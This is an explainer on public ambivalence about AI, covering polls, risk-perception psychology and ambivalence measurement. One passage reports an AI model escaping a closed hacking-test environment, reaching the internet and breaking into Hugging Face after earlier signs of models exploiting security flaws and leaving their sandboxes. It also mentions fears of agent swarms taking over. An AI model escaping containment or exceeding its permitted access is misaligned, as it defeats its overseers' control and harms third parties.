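# Public fear that unregulated AI will become too powerful, and how it coexists with enthusiasm

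## What people fear, what excites them, and how opinion is measured

In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos' yearly survey of 32 countries, almost as many people say that artificial intelligence (AI) makes them nervous as say that it makes them excited, and often the same people say both. Respondents in Asia and Latin America lean toward excitement, while those in Europe and North America lean toward nervousness.

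Psychology helps explain how people can be enthusiastic about a technology and also fear that it will grow too powerful without oversight. Researchers in the field studied mixed feelings long before anyone polled on AI. Surveys can then measure how many people feel both ways, what they fear, and which rules they want. The results of both kinds of research depend on how researchers ask their questions, more than headline percentages might suggest.

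Much of the excitement has ordinary causes. Ipsos found that 62% of workers credit AI with saving them time at work in the past year, including 70% of those with high incomes and 54% of those with low incomes. In the United States, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, found that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the past week. Most users were broadly positive, saying that chatbots had helped them learn new things or had given them better advice than family or friends might have. Yet 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. It is probably easier to hold both attitudes because people have already had most of these benefits but mostly expect the harms in the future, so they can worry about AI without denying that it has helped them.

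### Three meanings of "too powerful"

A pollster who asked whether AI is becoming too powerful would collect at least three different fears under one answer.

One fear is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act in ways people cannot direct, correct or stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found optimism about scientific advances, but also found that a majority worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), brought up the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A lack of regulation adds to this fear because the developer alone decides how to test a system, how to read the results and when to switch it off, and no outside body can inspect the work or order a halt. Regulation would not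 remove the fear entirely, because a law that binds the company cannot by itself make the system controllable.

Other people fear that AI will work exactly as its owner intends and give that owner, whether a company, a government or a small group, too much power. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates this fear from the fear of losing control of AI better than most polls do. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. This is an imperfect measure of the fear of concentrated power, since "harm others" covers a swindler using a chatbot as well as a state watching its citizens. Without regulation, AI's owners could also act with impunity. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that "we're just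 going to allow these companies to do whatever they want." But regulation also gives power to governments, which people with this fear may distrust too. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, found general support for regulation, together with low to middling trust in technology companies and often no great trust in governments.

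People can become irreversibly dependent on AI without a runaway machine or a villain, if they hand over tasks for convenience and after some years no longer have the skills or staff to take them back. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. A person can break that habit, but irreversible dependence across a whole society is harder to ask about in a survey. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* comes closer. It found that 27% of Americans use AI every day. For decisions about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for a medical procedure, fewer than one in ten would give an unsupervised AI the final say, and about half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) would keep AI out altogether. Without regulation, each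 employer or agency chooses for itself whether to keep a human in such decisions or maintain a fallback, and no one is responsible for the combined effect.

Most poll answers about "unregulated" AI are more safely read as "not regulated enough" than as "not regulated," because few places have no law at all that applies to AI. Respondents who call AI unregulated may mean that the law is weak, that nobody enforces it, or that they have never heard of any. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a study of many countries, only 43% thought their own country's existing laws were sufficient.

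### Ambivalent, neutral or unsure

A father whose daughter has just passed her driving test is delighted that he no longer has to collect her at midnight, but frightened because new drivers crash. He is ambivalent, meaning that he holds positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at the same time. A neighbor who hardly cares whether the girl drives is neutral, with no strong evaluation in either direction. An aunt abroad doesn't know how safe the local roads are or how well the girl drives, so she cannot say whether the license is good news. She is uncertain rather than ambivalent, because she has not yet formed an opinion.

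Suppose a pollster asks all of them to rate the new license from −5 (very bad) to +5 (very good). They may all answer 0.

Psychologists avoid the problem by collecting positive and negative ratings separately and calculating a score that is high when both are high. They call this objective ambivalence, to distinguish it from felt ambivalence, the conflict a person reports. The father might have a high score and still not feel torn.

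Polls on AI seldom distinguish ambivalence from neutrality. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 American adults, asked about the benefits and drawbacks of AI for society. Of those polled, 20% said the two were about equal and 19% said they didn't know. The separate "don't know" answer keeps uncertain people out of the middle group, but that group still combines people who see enormous benefits and enormous drawbacks with people who see little of either.

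### How a poll works

A poll is an attempt to learn about millions of people by asking a thousand or two. Its quality depends first on how the pollster finds them. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a known population, for instance from a list of home addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Chance alone then decides how far the sample differs from the population, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. The result is the margin of error. For a share p among n respondents, at the usual 95% level, it is

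margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 2,000 respondents and an answer near 50%, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The margin is larger for small groups within a poll, reaching about 7 points for a group of 195 respondents.

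Many polls on AI instead use opt-in samples, in which people volunteer for an online panel, usually for a small reward. In June 2018, for example, the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford surveyed Americans through YouGov. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept the 2,000 who best matched a target sample in gender, age, race and education. It had built that target from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. It then weighted the answers so that groups still too small in the sample counted for more, and adjusted the weights again to fit the 2016 presidential vote. Pollsters still work in much the same way. CBS News (2026) and YouGov weighted a May poll of 2,064 adults by gender, age, race and education, among other things.

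Matching and weighting correct only for differences that the pollster measures. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, an opt-in poll on AI will overstate comfort with it, and the margin of error won't include that error. Probability samples have a milder version of the same problem, because many of the people pollsters select never reply.

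The phrasing of the question matters just as much. A bipolar question puts positive and negative at two ends of one scale, so a person can report only the balance between them. In the best-known American example, from the Pew Research Center, about half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). A respondent in that half may be very excited and only slightly more concerned. Pew also offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in the poll that Roser (2026) compared with four others in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Without a middle answer, respondents have even less room to express mixed views. Rainie and Anderson set the statement that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose against the statement that it will help them find greater purpose; 64% sided with the first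 and 36% with the second, though a person could reasonably expect some of each.

When a survey asks about excitement and concern in separate questions, a person can agree with both. Ipsos can report that the same people feel both emotions only because it asks about each. However, some respondents agree with almost any statement, which inflates the overlap, and agreeing with both does not show which feeling a person would pick if they had to choose.

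Polls are still useful despite these problems. Roser found that wording and answer options changed the size of the results considerably, but in all five surveys more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Because that finding held across five wordings, it is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The evidence on mixed attitudes is more limited, and one reason may be the choice of survey questions. In a database that Dreksler and colleagues used, with about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, the vast majority of opinion questions concern what people know or believe about AI. Far fewer concern feelings such as excitement and fear.

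### From the 2018 survey to the events of 2026

Two political scientists, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, conducted the June 2018 survey and published it in January 2019. It records opinion from before most people had knowingly used AI. Respondents first read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, such as translation or the diagnosis of disease. According to *General attitudes toward AI*, the Center for the Governance of AI chapter with the basic results, 41% then supported the development of AI, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% did not know. Asked whether AI or robots require careful management, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. Even if the 18% who did not agree were all supporters of AI development, at least 23% of the public both supported it and wanted careful management, though wanting careful management is not the same as being afraid.

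Zhang and Dafoe also asked about a stronger technology, machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support dropped to 31%, with 27% opposed, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Some 34% expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, 26% expected them to do good, and 18% did not know. The 34% includes 12% who chose "extremely bad," an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. That 12% may include people who expected something terrible short of extinction.

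These were distant worries. Of 15 possible global disasters, respondents rated harmful consequences of AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely, with a 45% chance within ten years. The more immediate fears were about how people would use AI. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* covers 13 problems that AI might pose for governments and companies. Figures from the Center for the Governance of AI show that respondents gave AI-assisted surveillance and digital manipulation each an average 69% chance of affecting many Americans within a decade, compared with 55% for a critical failure of an AI system. In 2026, Quinnipiac's respondents also ranked misuse above a threat from AI itself, but the questions differ too much to measure change.

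The 2018 results are difficult to compare with later polls because most respondents who considered the question did not think that Google Translate, Google Search or Netflix recommendations used AI. They were giving opinions about a technology they mostly did not recognize in their own lives.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and for the first time large numbers of people knowingly talked to an AI system. Ipsos found that attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and have changed little since. ChatGPT appeared in that interval, but much else happened too, so comparing the two surveys cannot isolate its effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 33,700 people signed it, according to *AI policy insights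 from the AIMS survey*. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Its signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers.

Loss of control became a news story in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a closed environment with limited internet access. The German broadcaster DW, citing the company's account, reported that the AI escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident." In August the company published a technical report on the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed, or failed to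 act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with Amodei, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Not everyone agreed. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech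 industry* (2026) followed on September 16, and President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

CBS News published its poll results on September 18, Quinnipiac on September 30 and the Associated Press on October 8, all within four weeks of Amodei's call. High levels of fear in any of these polls could come from that month's news or from views people had held for years, and one poll isn't enough to tell which. But Rainie and Anderson finished their interviews on May 18, so neither the break-in nor the calls for a slowdown can explain the worries they recorded.

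## How people weigh the risks and benefits of a technology

That summer's news can't explain the worries about AI that people already had in May 2026. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some technologies frighten people more than others that kill far more of their users. They ask people to rate how dangerous and how useful a technology is. These ratings are called perceived risk and perceived benefit, and they can differ from the measured danger and usefulness. The best-known finding is that people who rate a technology as more dangerous usually rate it as less useful. That finding alone would suggest that people who are excited about AI should be fairly calm about its dangers.

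### Dread and the unknown

Car crashes kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published an early attempt to explain such reactions. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, had proposed inferring acceptable levels of risk from economic data. Fischhoff's group instead asked people directly, a method now known as the psychometric approach. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, about 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power. Some rated the risks and others the benefits. Participants generally thought the current risks were unacceptably high.

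The participants also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind such patterns, reduced the nine qualities to two. Later studies with longer lists of hazards labeled these dimensions dread and unknown risk.

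A hazard scores high on dread if people feel a gut fear of it and believe they cannot control it, it could kill many at once, or it threatens people who never agreed to it. Danger to future generations and an unfair distribution of benefits and harms also raise the score. The unknown dimension covers hazards that are new, cause delayed or invisible harm, and are poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. In Slovic's later work, dread was the more important of the two. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

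The two dimensions have largely held up. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with a diverse group of US residents. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025) added newer worries such as global warming and fake news and surveyed 382 people online. It found the same two dimensions in ratings averaged across everyone, but only modest support for them in individuals' ratings. Dread and the unknown therefore describe how hazards differ better than they describe how any particular person thinks.

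Placing AI on the two dimensions takes some guesswork, because the term covers very different hazards. A chatbot that helps with homework should score low on dread, since people choose to use it, can stop at any time, and are rarely killed by a wrong answer. It is also becoming less unknown, now that most American adults use such systems every week. A system that escapes human control should score high on both dimensions. The people affected could not control it, nearly all of them would have had no say in building it, and it could harm many of them at once. The risk is also largely unknown, since nobody has lived through a large-scale case and specialists disagree about how likely one is. A person can therefore be enthusiastic about the chatbot and afraid of the runaway system without being inconsistent.

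The other two fears, concentrated power and growing dependence on AI, should score differently from loss of control. People do not choose to live under a company or government with too much power, and the gains go mostly to its owners, which raises dread. But surveillance and propaganda are old, so this fear should score lower on the unknown dimension than loss of control does. Dependence is harder to dread, because each person chooses to use AI and the damage comes slowly. If the theory is right, dependence should worry people the least of the three, however likely it is.

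### One feeling behind two judgments

The more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they usually think it is. They tend to see vaccines and antibiotics as very useful and not very risky, and cigarettes as the reverse. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that this pattern is odd, because actual risk and benefit should tend to rise together. Very useful things may be safe or dangerous, but people seldom tolerate something both dangerous and useless.

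In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity judged its risks to be low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. Judging both the risks and the benefits of something from one overall feeling about it is called the affect heuristic. This shortcut saves effort, because it is much easier to notice that nuclear power feels bad than to estimate accident rates and fuel supplies.

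Another, less emotional explanation was that someone asked about the risks of cars might subtract the benefits and report the net risk. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish between the explanations.

In the first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. About half had no time limit, and the rest had 5.2 seconds per rating, with a countdown on the screen. If people rely on feelings when they have no time to think, the link between the two ratings should be stronger under time pressure. Correlation measures this link on a scale from −1 (one rating always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to +1. The correlation across participants, averaged over the items, was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the figures were +0.07 and −0.71. With only 26 to 28 people per group, figures for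 single items are unreliable, but 19 of the 23 moved in the expected direction.

The other experiment was a stronger test because it tried to change people's judgment of either risk or benefit and measured the effect on the other. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated all three again. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power and did not mention its usefulness. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02. Someone judging risks and benefits separately would have had no reason to change the benefit rating.

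Individual responses varied a good deal around the averages. The texts moved the intended rating, of either a technology's danger or its usefulness, in the intended direction only half of the time. When they did, the students' other rating moved the opposite way, as the affect heuristic predicts, in just 45% of cases. It stayed the same in 31% and moved in the same direction in 23%. The affect heuristic is therefore a tendency, and more than half of these changes in opinion did not follow it.

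Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same inverse effect, except that reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. The original experiment had suggested this exception, since its only two failed predictions came from texts about the small benefits of nuclear power and food preservatives. If AI works the same way, arguing that it is less useful than advertised will not make people more afraid of it, but news about its dangers may well make it seem less useful. Efendic and colleagues also pointed out that neither study measured whether a change in one rating affected the other through people's feelings, so affect is only a probable explanation for the well-established inverse relation.

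### Worldviews

The affect heuristic does not explain where the feeling comes from. The cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982, offers one explanation. They argued that people fear whatever threatens the way of life they prefer, and that ways of life differ in how strongly people belong to a group and how far rank and rules should govern what they do.

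The answers produce four outlooks. Individualists want few ties and few rules, so they see new technology as an opportunity and worry more about regulators than about the technology. Egalitarians value the group but distrust rank, and they suspect large companies of endangering everyone else for profit. Hierarchists accept both the group and its ranks, and they will tolerate a danger once the proper authorities have approved it. Fatalists feel bound by rules that others made and see little point in worrying about what they cannot change. The Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI sounded like a fatalist, though one remark is weak evidence of his outlook.

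The theory suggests that hierarchists are the most likely to combine enthusiasm for AI with a demand for oversight, because they accept powerful machines as long as someone responsible is in charge. An egalitarian who fears the same machines might instead want to break up the companies that own them. These two people could give the same answer in a poll about regulation for nearly opposite reasons.

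Researchers who turned these outlooks into questionnaires found a weaker effect than the theory led them to expect. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg concluded that such questionnaires explain roughly a tenth or less of the differences in perceived risk between people. *In AI We Trust* (2025), based on a national survey of US adults, found that greater trust in those who manage AI went with more support for it, but that the strength or direction of this link differed significantly between liberals and conservatives. This gives cultural theory some indirect support but doesn't test it, because political labels are a crude substitute for the four outlooks.

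### Support with fear: nuclear power and biotechnology

People supported technologies that frightened them long before AI. In the mid-2000s the British government was reconsidering nuclear power, partly to limit climate change. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in Britain in 2005. Just over half would accept new nuclear power stations if these helped against climate change, but few preferred them to other options, and most thought renewable energy was a better answer. Pidgeon's group called this attitude "reluctant acceptance." People still worried about accidents and radioactive waste, but they weighed those worries against the danger of climate change.

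The parallel with AI is only partial, because hardly anyone was excited about nuclear reactors the way people are about chatbots. Reluctant acceptance better describes someone who dislikes the race to build AI but would rather their own country win it.

Biotechnology is a closer match. From the 1990s on, the social psychologist George Gaskell and colleagues studied attitudes to it through the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. For each application, such as genetically modified food or genetic tests for disease, respondents said whether it was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. If the answers are treated as yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations, but most people with clear views gave one of three. Supporters found the application useful, acceptable and safe, and wanted governments to encourage it. Opponents disagreed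 on every point. The third group, which Gaskell and colleagues called "risk-tolerant supporters," thought the application was risky but agreed with the supporters on everything else, including that governments should encourage it.

Surveys about biotechnology suggested that Europeans would accept some risk from an application they considered useful, but that moral objections worked almost like a veto. A survey that asked only whether biotechnology was good or bad would have missed these distinctions. In a later analysis of genetically modified food, Gaskell and colleagues concluded that many people rejected it mainly because they saw no benefit in it, and that for some of them the perceived risk hardly mattered. Reassuring this last group about safety would have done little to change their minds.

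### Seventy-one futures for AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a German study, is the fullest test of these ideas on AI. The researchers wrote 71 statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, from "AI is humorous" to "AI destroys humanity." They recruited adults from an online panel to resemble the German population and kept 1,100 after removing careless and incomplete answers. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The ratings used six-point scales with no midpoint, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100.

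The average scenario scored +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for value. Only 16 of the 71 scenarios had a positive average value, and AI that improves health scored highest. The ratings were negative partly because the scenarios included warfare, loneliness and criminal misuse. In PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Brauner left open whether the negative ratings came from the choice of topics or from a German habit of worrying.

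The ratings partly support the predicted order of fears. AI that humans can no longer control scored +57 for risk, while AI that makes society lazy, the nearest statement to dependence, scored +38. Results for concentrated power were mixed, with AI that supervises people's private lives at +67 and AI under the influence of an elite at +45. Participants rated the destruction of humanity at +42, below all of these except laziness. They also thought it unlikely to happen, which may have lowered some of their risk ratings. The study did not ask about dread or the unknown separately, so the match with the theory is suggestive at best.

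The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, however, was clear. Participants saw riskier scenarios as less useful, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 scenarios. People who saw more risk in AI generally also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 across participants.

Brauner and colleagues then asked how far risk and benefit together predict whether people see a scenario as good or bad. They used linear regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce one rating from others. On the scale from −100 to +100, the result was approximately

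value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit.

The scenario in which humans lose control of AI had an average perceived risk of 57.2 and an average perceived benefit of −23.8, so the formula gives a value of 1.4 − 28.8 − 16.9, or about −44. The actual average value was −46. For self-driving cars, with a risk of 36.1 and a benefit of 22.3, the formula gives −1, and the actual average was +4. Under the formula, a ten-point gain in perceived benefit raises a scenario's value more than a ten-point drop in perceived risk. This agrees with Gaskell's conclusion about genetically modified food and helps explain how people can accept an application they consider dangerous.

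The formula accounts for 96.4% of the variance in average value between the scenarios. Each scenario's score is an average over about 230 people, which cancels out nearly everything that makes one person's answer different from another's, including mood, experience and politics. Only the differences between scenarios remain, such as between AI in warfare and AI in elderly care. The formula therefore shows that Germans as a group like the scenarios they find useful and safe, but it doesn't explain why one German likes AI more than another does.

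The figure for differences between people is lower but still high. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, used each participant's average ratings and found that risk and benefit explained 82% of the differences in value between members of the public. Even this figure probably overstates the support for the theory. People rated usefulness and value moments apart on similar scales, and "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning. People who based all their ratings on a single overall feeling, as the affect heuristic describes, would also produce a high figure without weighing anything.

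How people weigh risk against benefit may vary by country. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, presented the same scenarios to 60 people in China and 52 in Germany. The Chinese participants gave risk and benefit almost equal weight, while the Germans gave more weight to benefit. Both groups were small convenience samples, so the difference is more a lead for further research than a finding about either country.

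At the end of the large German survey, 45% of participants chose human control and supervision as what AI governance should focus on. Transparency was the next most common choice, at 13%.

### What experts see differently

To compare the public with experts, Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 AI researchers by email and kept 119 of the responses, most of them from people working in Germany. On average, these experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, but still gave them a slightly negative value (−4, compared with the public's −20).

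The experts were less optimistic than the public about criminal misuse of AI, which they rated as both more likely and worse. But they thought runaway AI was less likely. On average, the public expected humans to lose control of AI within ten years (+18 for likelihood), while the experts expected that they would not (−24). Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so individual scores are imprecise. The experts were academics who answered an invitation from colleagues, and their views may not represent those of the people who build the largest systems. They also answered before the events of 2026.

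The experts' ratings of risk and benefit were less closely linked than the public's, with a correlation of −0.30 compared with −0.64. Those ratings also explained only 55% of the variation in how the experts rated value. Perhaps people who know a technology well can judge its dangers separately from its uses, much as the Australian students did when they weren't rushed. If so, seeing AI as both very useful and very dangerous could be a sign of having thought about it. But the experts and the public also differed in age, sex and many other ways, so the study cannot show whether expertise explains the gap.

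Brauner and colleagues concluded that experts give less weight to risk than the public does. This holds when they compare people, with a risk weight of −0.20 for experts and −0.36 for the public. When they compared scenarios instead, the risk weights were almost the same, at −0.48 and −0.50, but experts gave more weight to benefits. The data therefore don't show that experts dismiss danger.

### Trust

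Few people can inspect an AI system for themselves, so how they judge its risks and benefits depends on whom they believe. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025) surveyed 981 US adults and compared four explanations of what people think of AI: trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI, media use, and knowledge. Trust was the strongest predictor and knowledge the weakest. People who trusted AI companies and science had a better opinion of AI.

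The result needs careful interpretation because trust in AI companies is close to being an opinion of AI. Someone who loves a chatbot may come to trust its maker, so trust could be either a cause or an effect of liking AI. Still, the result helps explain why fear concentrates on unregulated AI. A person can think highly of the technology but poorly of the people running it, and outside rules would give that person some of the reassurance that trust cannot.

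Survey findings differ on whether people who know more are less worried about AI. In Li and colleagues' survey, people with higher science literacy had more negative views of AI. Germans who reported more understanding of AI and confidence in using it saw slightly less risk and somewhat more benefit. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which surveyed Chinese adults, found that those with higher AI literacy saw both more risk and more benefit. The three studies measured different kinds of knowledge in different countries, which may be enough to explain the different results.

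Trust, too, may increase fear as well as reduce it. In the Chinese survey, people who believed that automated systems mean well saw less risk in AI. But people generally inclined to trust automation saw slightly more benefit and slightly more risk. The researchers called this combination "vigilant trust" and suggested that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to it and so also notice its dangers. The effect was small, and the survey measured everything at one time, so vigilant trust is better treated as a hypothesis.

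### Room for both views

People can rate both the risks and the benefits of a technology as high even when the two ratings are inversely related. For example, three people might score AI from 1 to 7, with the first giving it 7 for benefit and 5 for risk, the second 6 and 6, and the third 5 and 7. Benefit falls exactly as risk rises, so the correlation is −1, the strongest possible inverse relation, yet all three think AI is both quite useful and quite dangerous. This can happen because a correlation depends on how people's scores compare with each other's, not on how high the scores are overall.

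The same holds if people simply judge risk and benefit as high or low. Suppose that 100 people answer as follows.

| | High risk | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Low benefit** | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two cells in which the answers match (high–high and low–low), minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

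(30 × 5 − 30 × 35) / √(60 × 40 × 65 × 35) = −900 / 2,337 ≈ −0.39.

That is a clear inverse relation, large enough for researchers to report with confidence in a large sample. Still, 30 of the 100 people see both high benefit and high risk. If the two judgments were unrelated, the number would be 39, since 60% of the 65 people who see high risk would also see high benefit.

The affect heuristic could not have reduced the overlap much further. If 60 out of 100 people see high benefit and 65 see high risk, at least 25 must see both, because the two groups add up to 125. Likewise, where large majorities see the benefits of AI and large majorities see its risks, many people must see both, however strong the heuristic is.

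The German survey's averages show a similar overlap, but across scenarios rather than people. On average, participants rated 29 of the 71 scenarios as both risky and useful, including AI that diagnoses illness, AI that learns faster than humans and AI that can improve itself. They rated 39 as risky and not useful, and only one, AI as a conversation partner in elderly care, as useful and fairly safe. But a scenario could average high on both risk and benefit either because individual people see both or because some see mainly the risk and others mainly the benefit. To tell which, researchers have to look at individual answers, for example with latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents by their patterns of answers.

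The Chinese survey points more strongly to fear and enthusiasm coexisting. Interviewers visited people at home in 31 provinces and regions and asked how much they agreed with separate sets of statements about AI's benefits and risks. Average agreement was 4.97 out of 7 for the benefits and 4.50 for the risks, both above the midpoint of 4. People who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI applications, with a correlation of 0.11, whereas the affect heuristic would predict less willingness. One possible reason is that people who follow AI closely notice both its uses and its dangers. Another is that some respondents tend to agree with almost any statement. The analysis left out more than a third of the 10,294 people interviewed because they had answered "don't know" to important questions, and those people may well have felt less strongly about both the benefits and the risks.

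## Mixed attitudes in psychology: scales and laboratory experiments

Psychologists measure ambivalence in each person, because it is an individual's attitude and a correlation describes a group. They have measured it for subjects as different as food and online shopping, and more recently for robots and AI.

### One score from two ratings

A scale from "negative" to "positive" works well only if liking something more means disliking it less. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued in 1994 that liking and disliking are partly independent. Good news about a technology may improve a person's view of its merits without reducing their worries, and some experiences may strengthen both. Attitudes to robots seem to fit this account. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, describe an earlier questionnaire on humanoid robots with separate scales for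 positive and negative attitudes. Among 1,000 Japanese respondents, the correlation between the two scales was 0.01, whereas it would be close to −1 if the attitudes were opposites.

In 1995, Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin proposed a formula for objective ambivalence that researchers still use:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

P is the positive rating, N is the negative rating, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference between them, regardless of which is higher. The first part is the average of the two ratings. The second part lowers the score when the ratings differ. Suppose three people rate the good and bad sides of AI on scales from 1 to 7.

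| Positive rating | Negative rating | Average strength | Difference | Ambivalence | Balance (P − N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

A bipolar question measures something like the last column. The person with two 6s and the person with two 2s would both pick the midpoint, but the formula gives them scores of 6 and 2. The person who gave 6 and 2 leans clearly one way and scores 0.

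The formula can also be written as

ambivalence = (3 × lower rating − higher rating)/2.

Each extra point on the lower rating adds 1.5 to the score, while each extra point on the higher one subtracts 0.5. Someone who rates the good side 7 and the bad side 5 therefore scores 4, the same as someone who rates both sides 4. An enthusiast with serious worries can look just like a person with moderate views unless the researcher also reports the two ratings.

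Researchers must also calculate each person's score before averaging. If half of a group rates AI 7 and 1 and the other half rates it 1 and 7, the group's average ratings are 4 and 4, and the formula gives 4. But nobody in this divided group is ambivalent, and each person's score is −2.

### Feeling torn

Psychologists usually measure felt ambivalence with three questions that go back to Joseph Priester and Richard Petty's work in 1996. The questions cover conflicting thoughts and feelings, indecision, and mixed feelings. People with stronger opposing evaluations generally report more conflict, but the link is loose. *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) explains that opposing evaluations cause conflict only when both are on a person's mind and matter to them at that moment. For example, someone might use a chatbot all day and read about runaway AI at night without connecting the two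 until a pollster asks about AI.

Ambivalence can be unpleasant. In experiments, ambivalent people report more negative feelings and show signs of physical arousal. This conflict arises before a decision, whereas cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having already acted or chosen against one's beliefs. The discomfort of ambivalence can be mild, however. In *An Examination of Whether Mindfulness Can Predict the Relationship*, a study of the link between objective and felt ambivalence, participants rated how strongly genetically modified food made them feel 11 negative emotions, such as tension and fear. The average was 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 7.

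### What ambivalent people do

People take longer to judge things they feel ambivalent about. Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues (2015), in *The path of ambivalence*, tracked the computer mouse as participants chose between a positive and a negative evaluation. The movements showed that participants were also drawn to the option they did not choose, a hesitation that a yes-or-no poll answer does not record.

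Outside the laboratory, ambivalent people may put off a decision or avoid the subject altogether. They also pay more attention to what their peers think. In some studies, they favor material that supports the side they already lean toward, while in others they consider the evidence more thoroughly and are less prone to bias. Both could be attempts to end the conflict, either by defending an existing leaning or by learning enough to choose.

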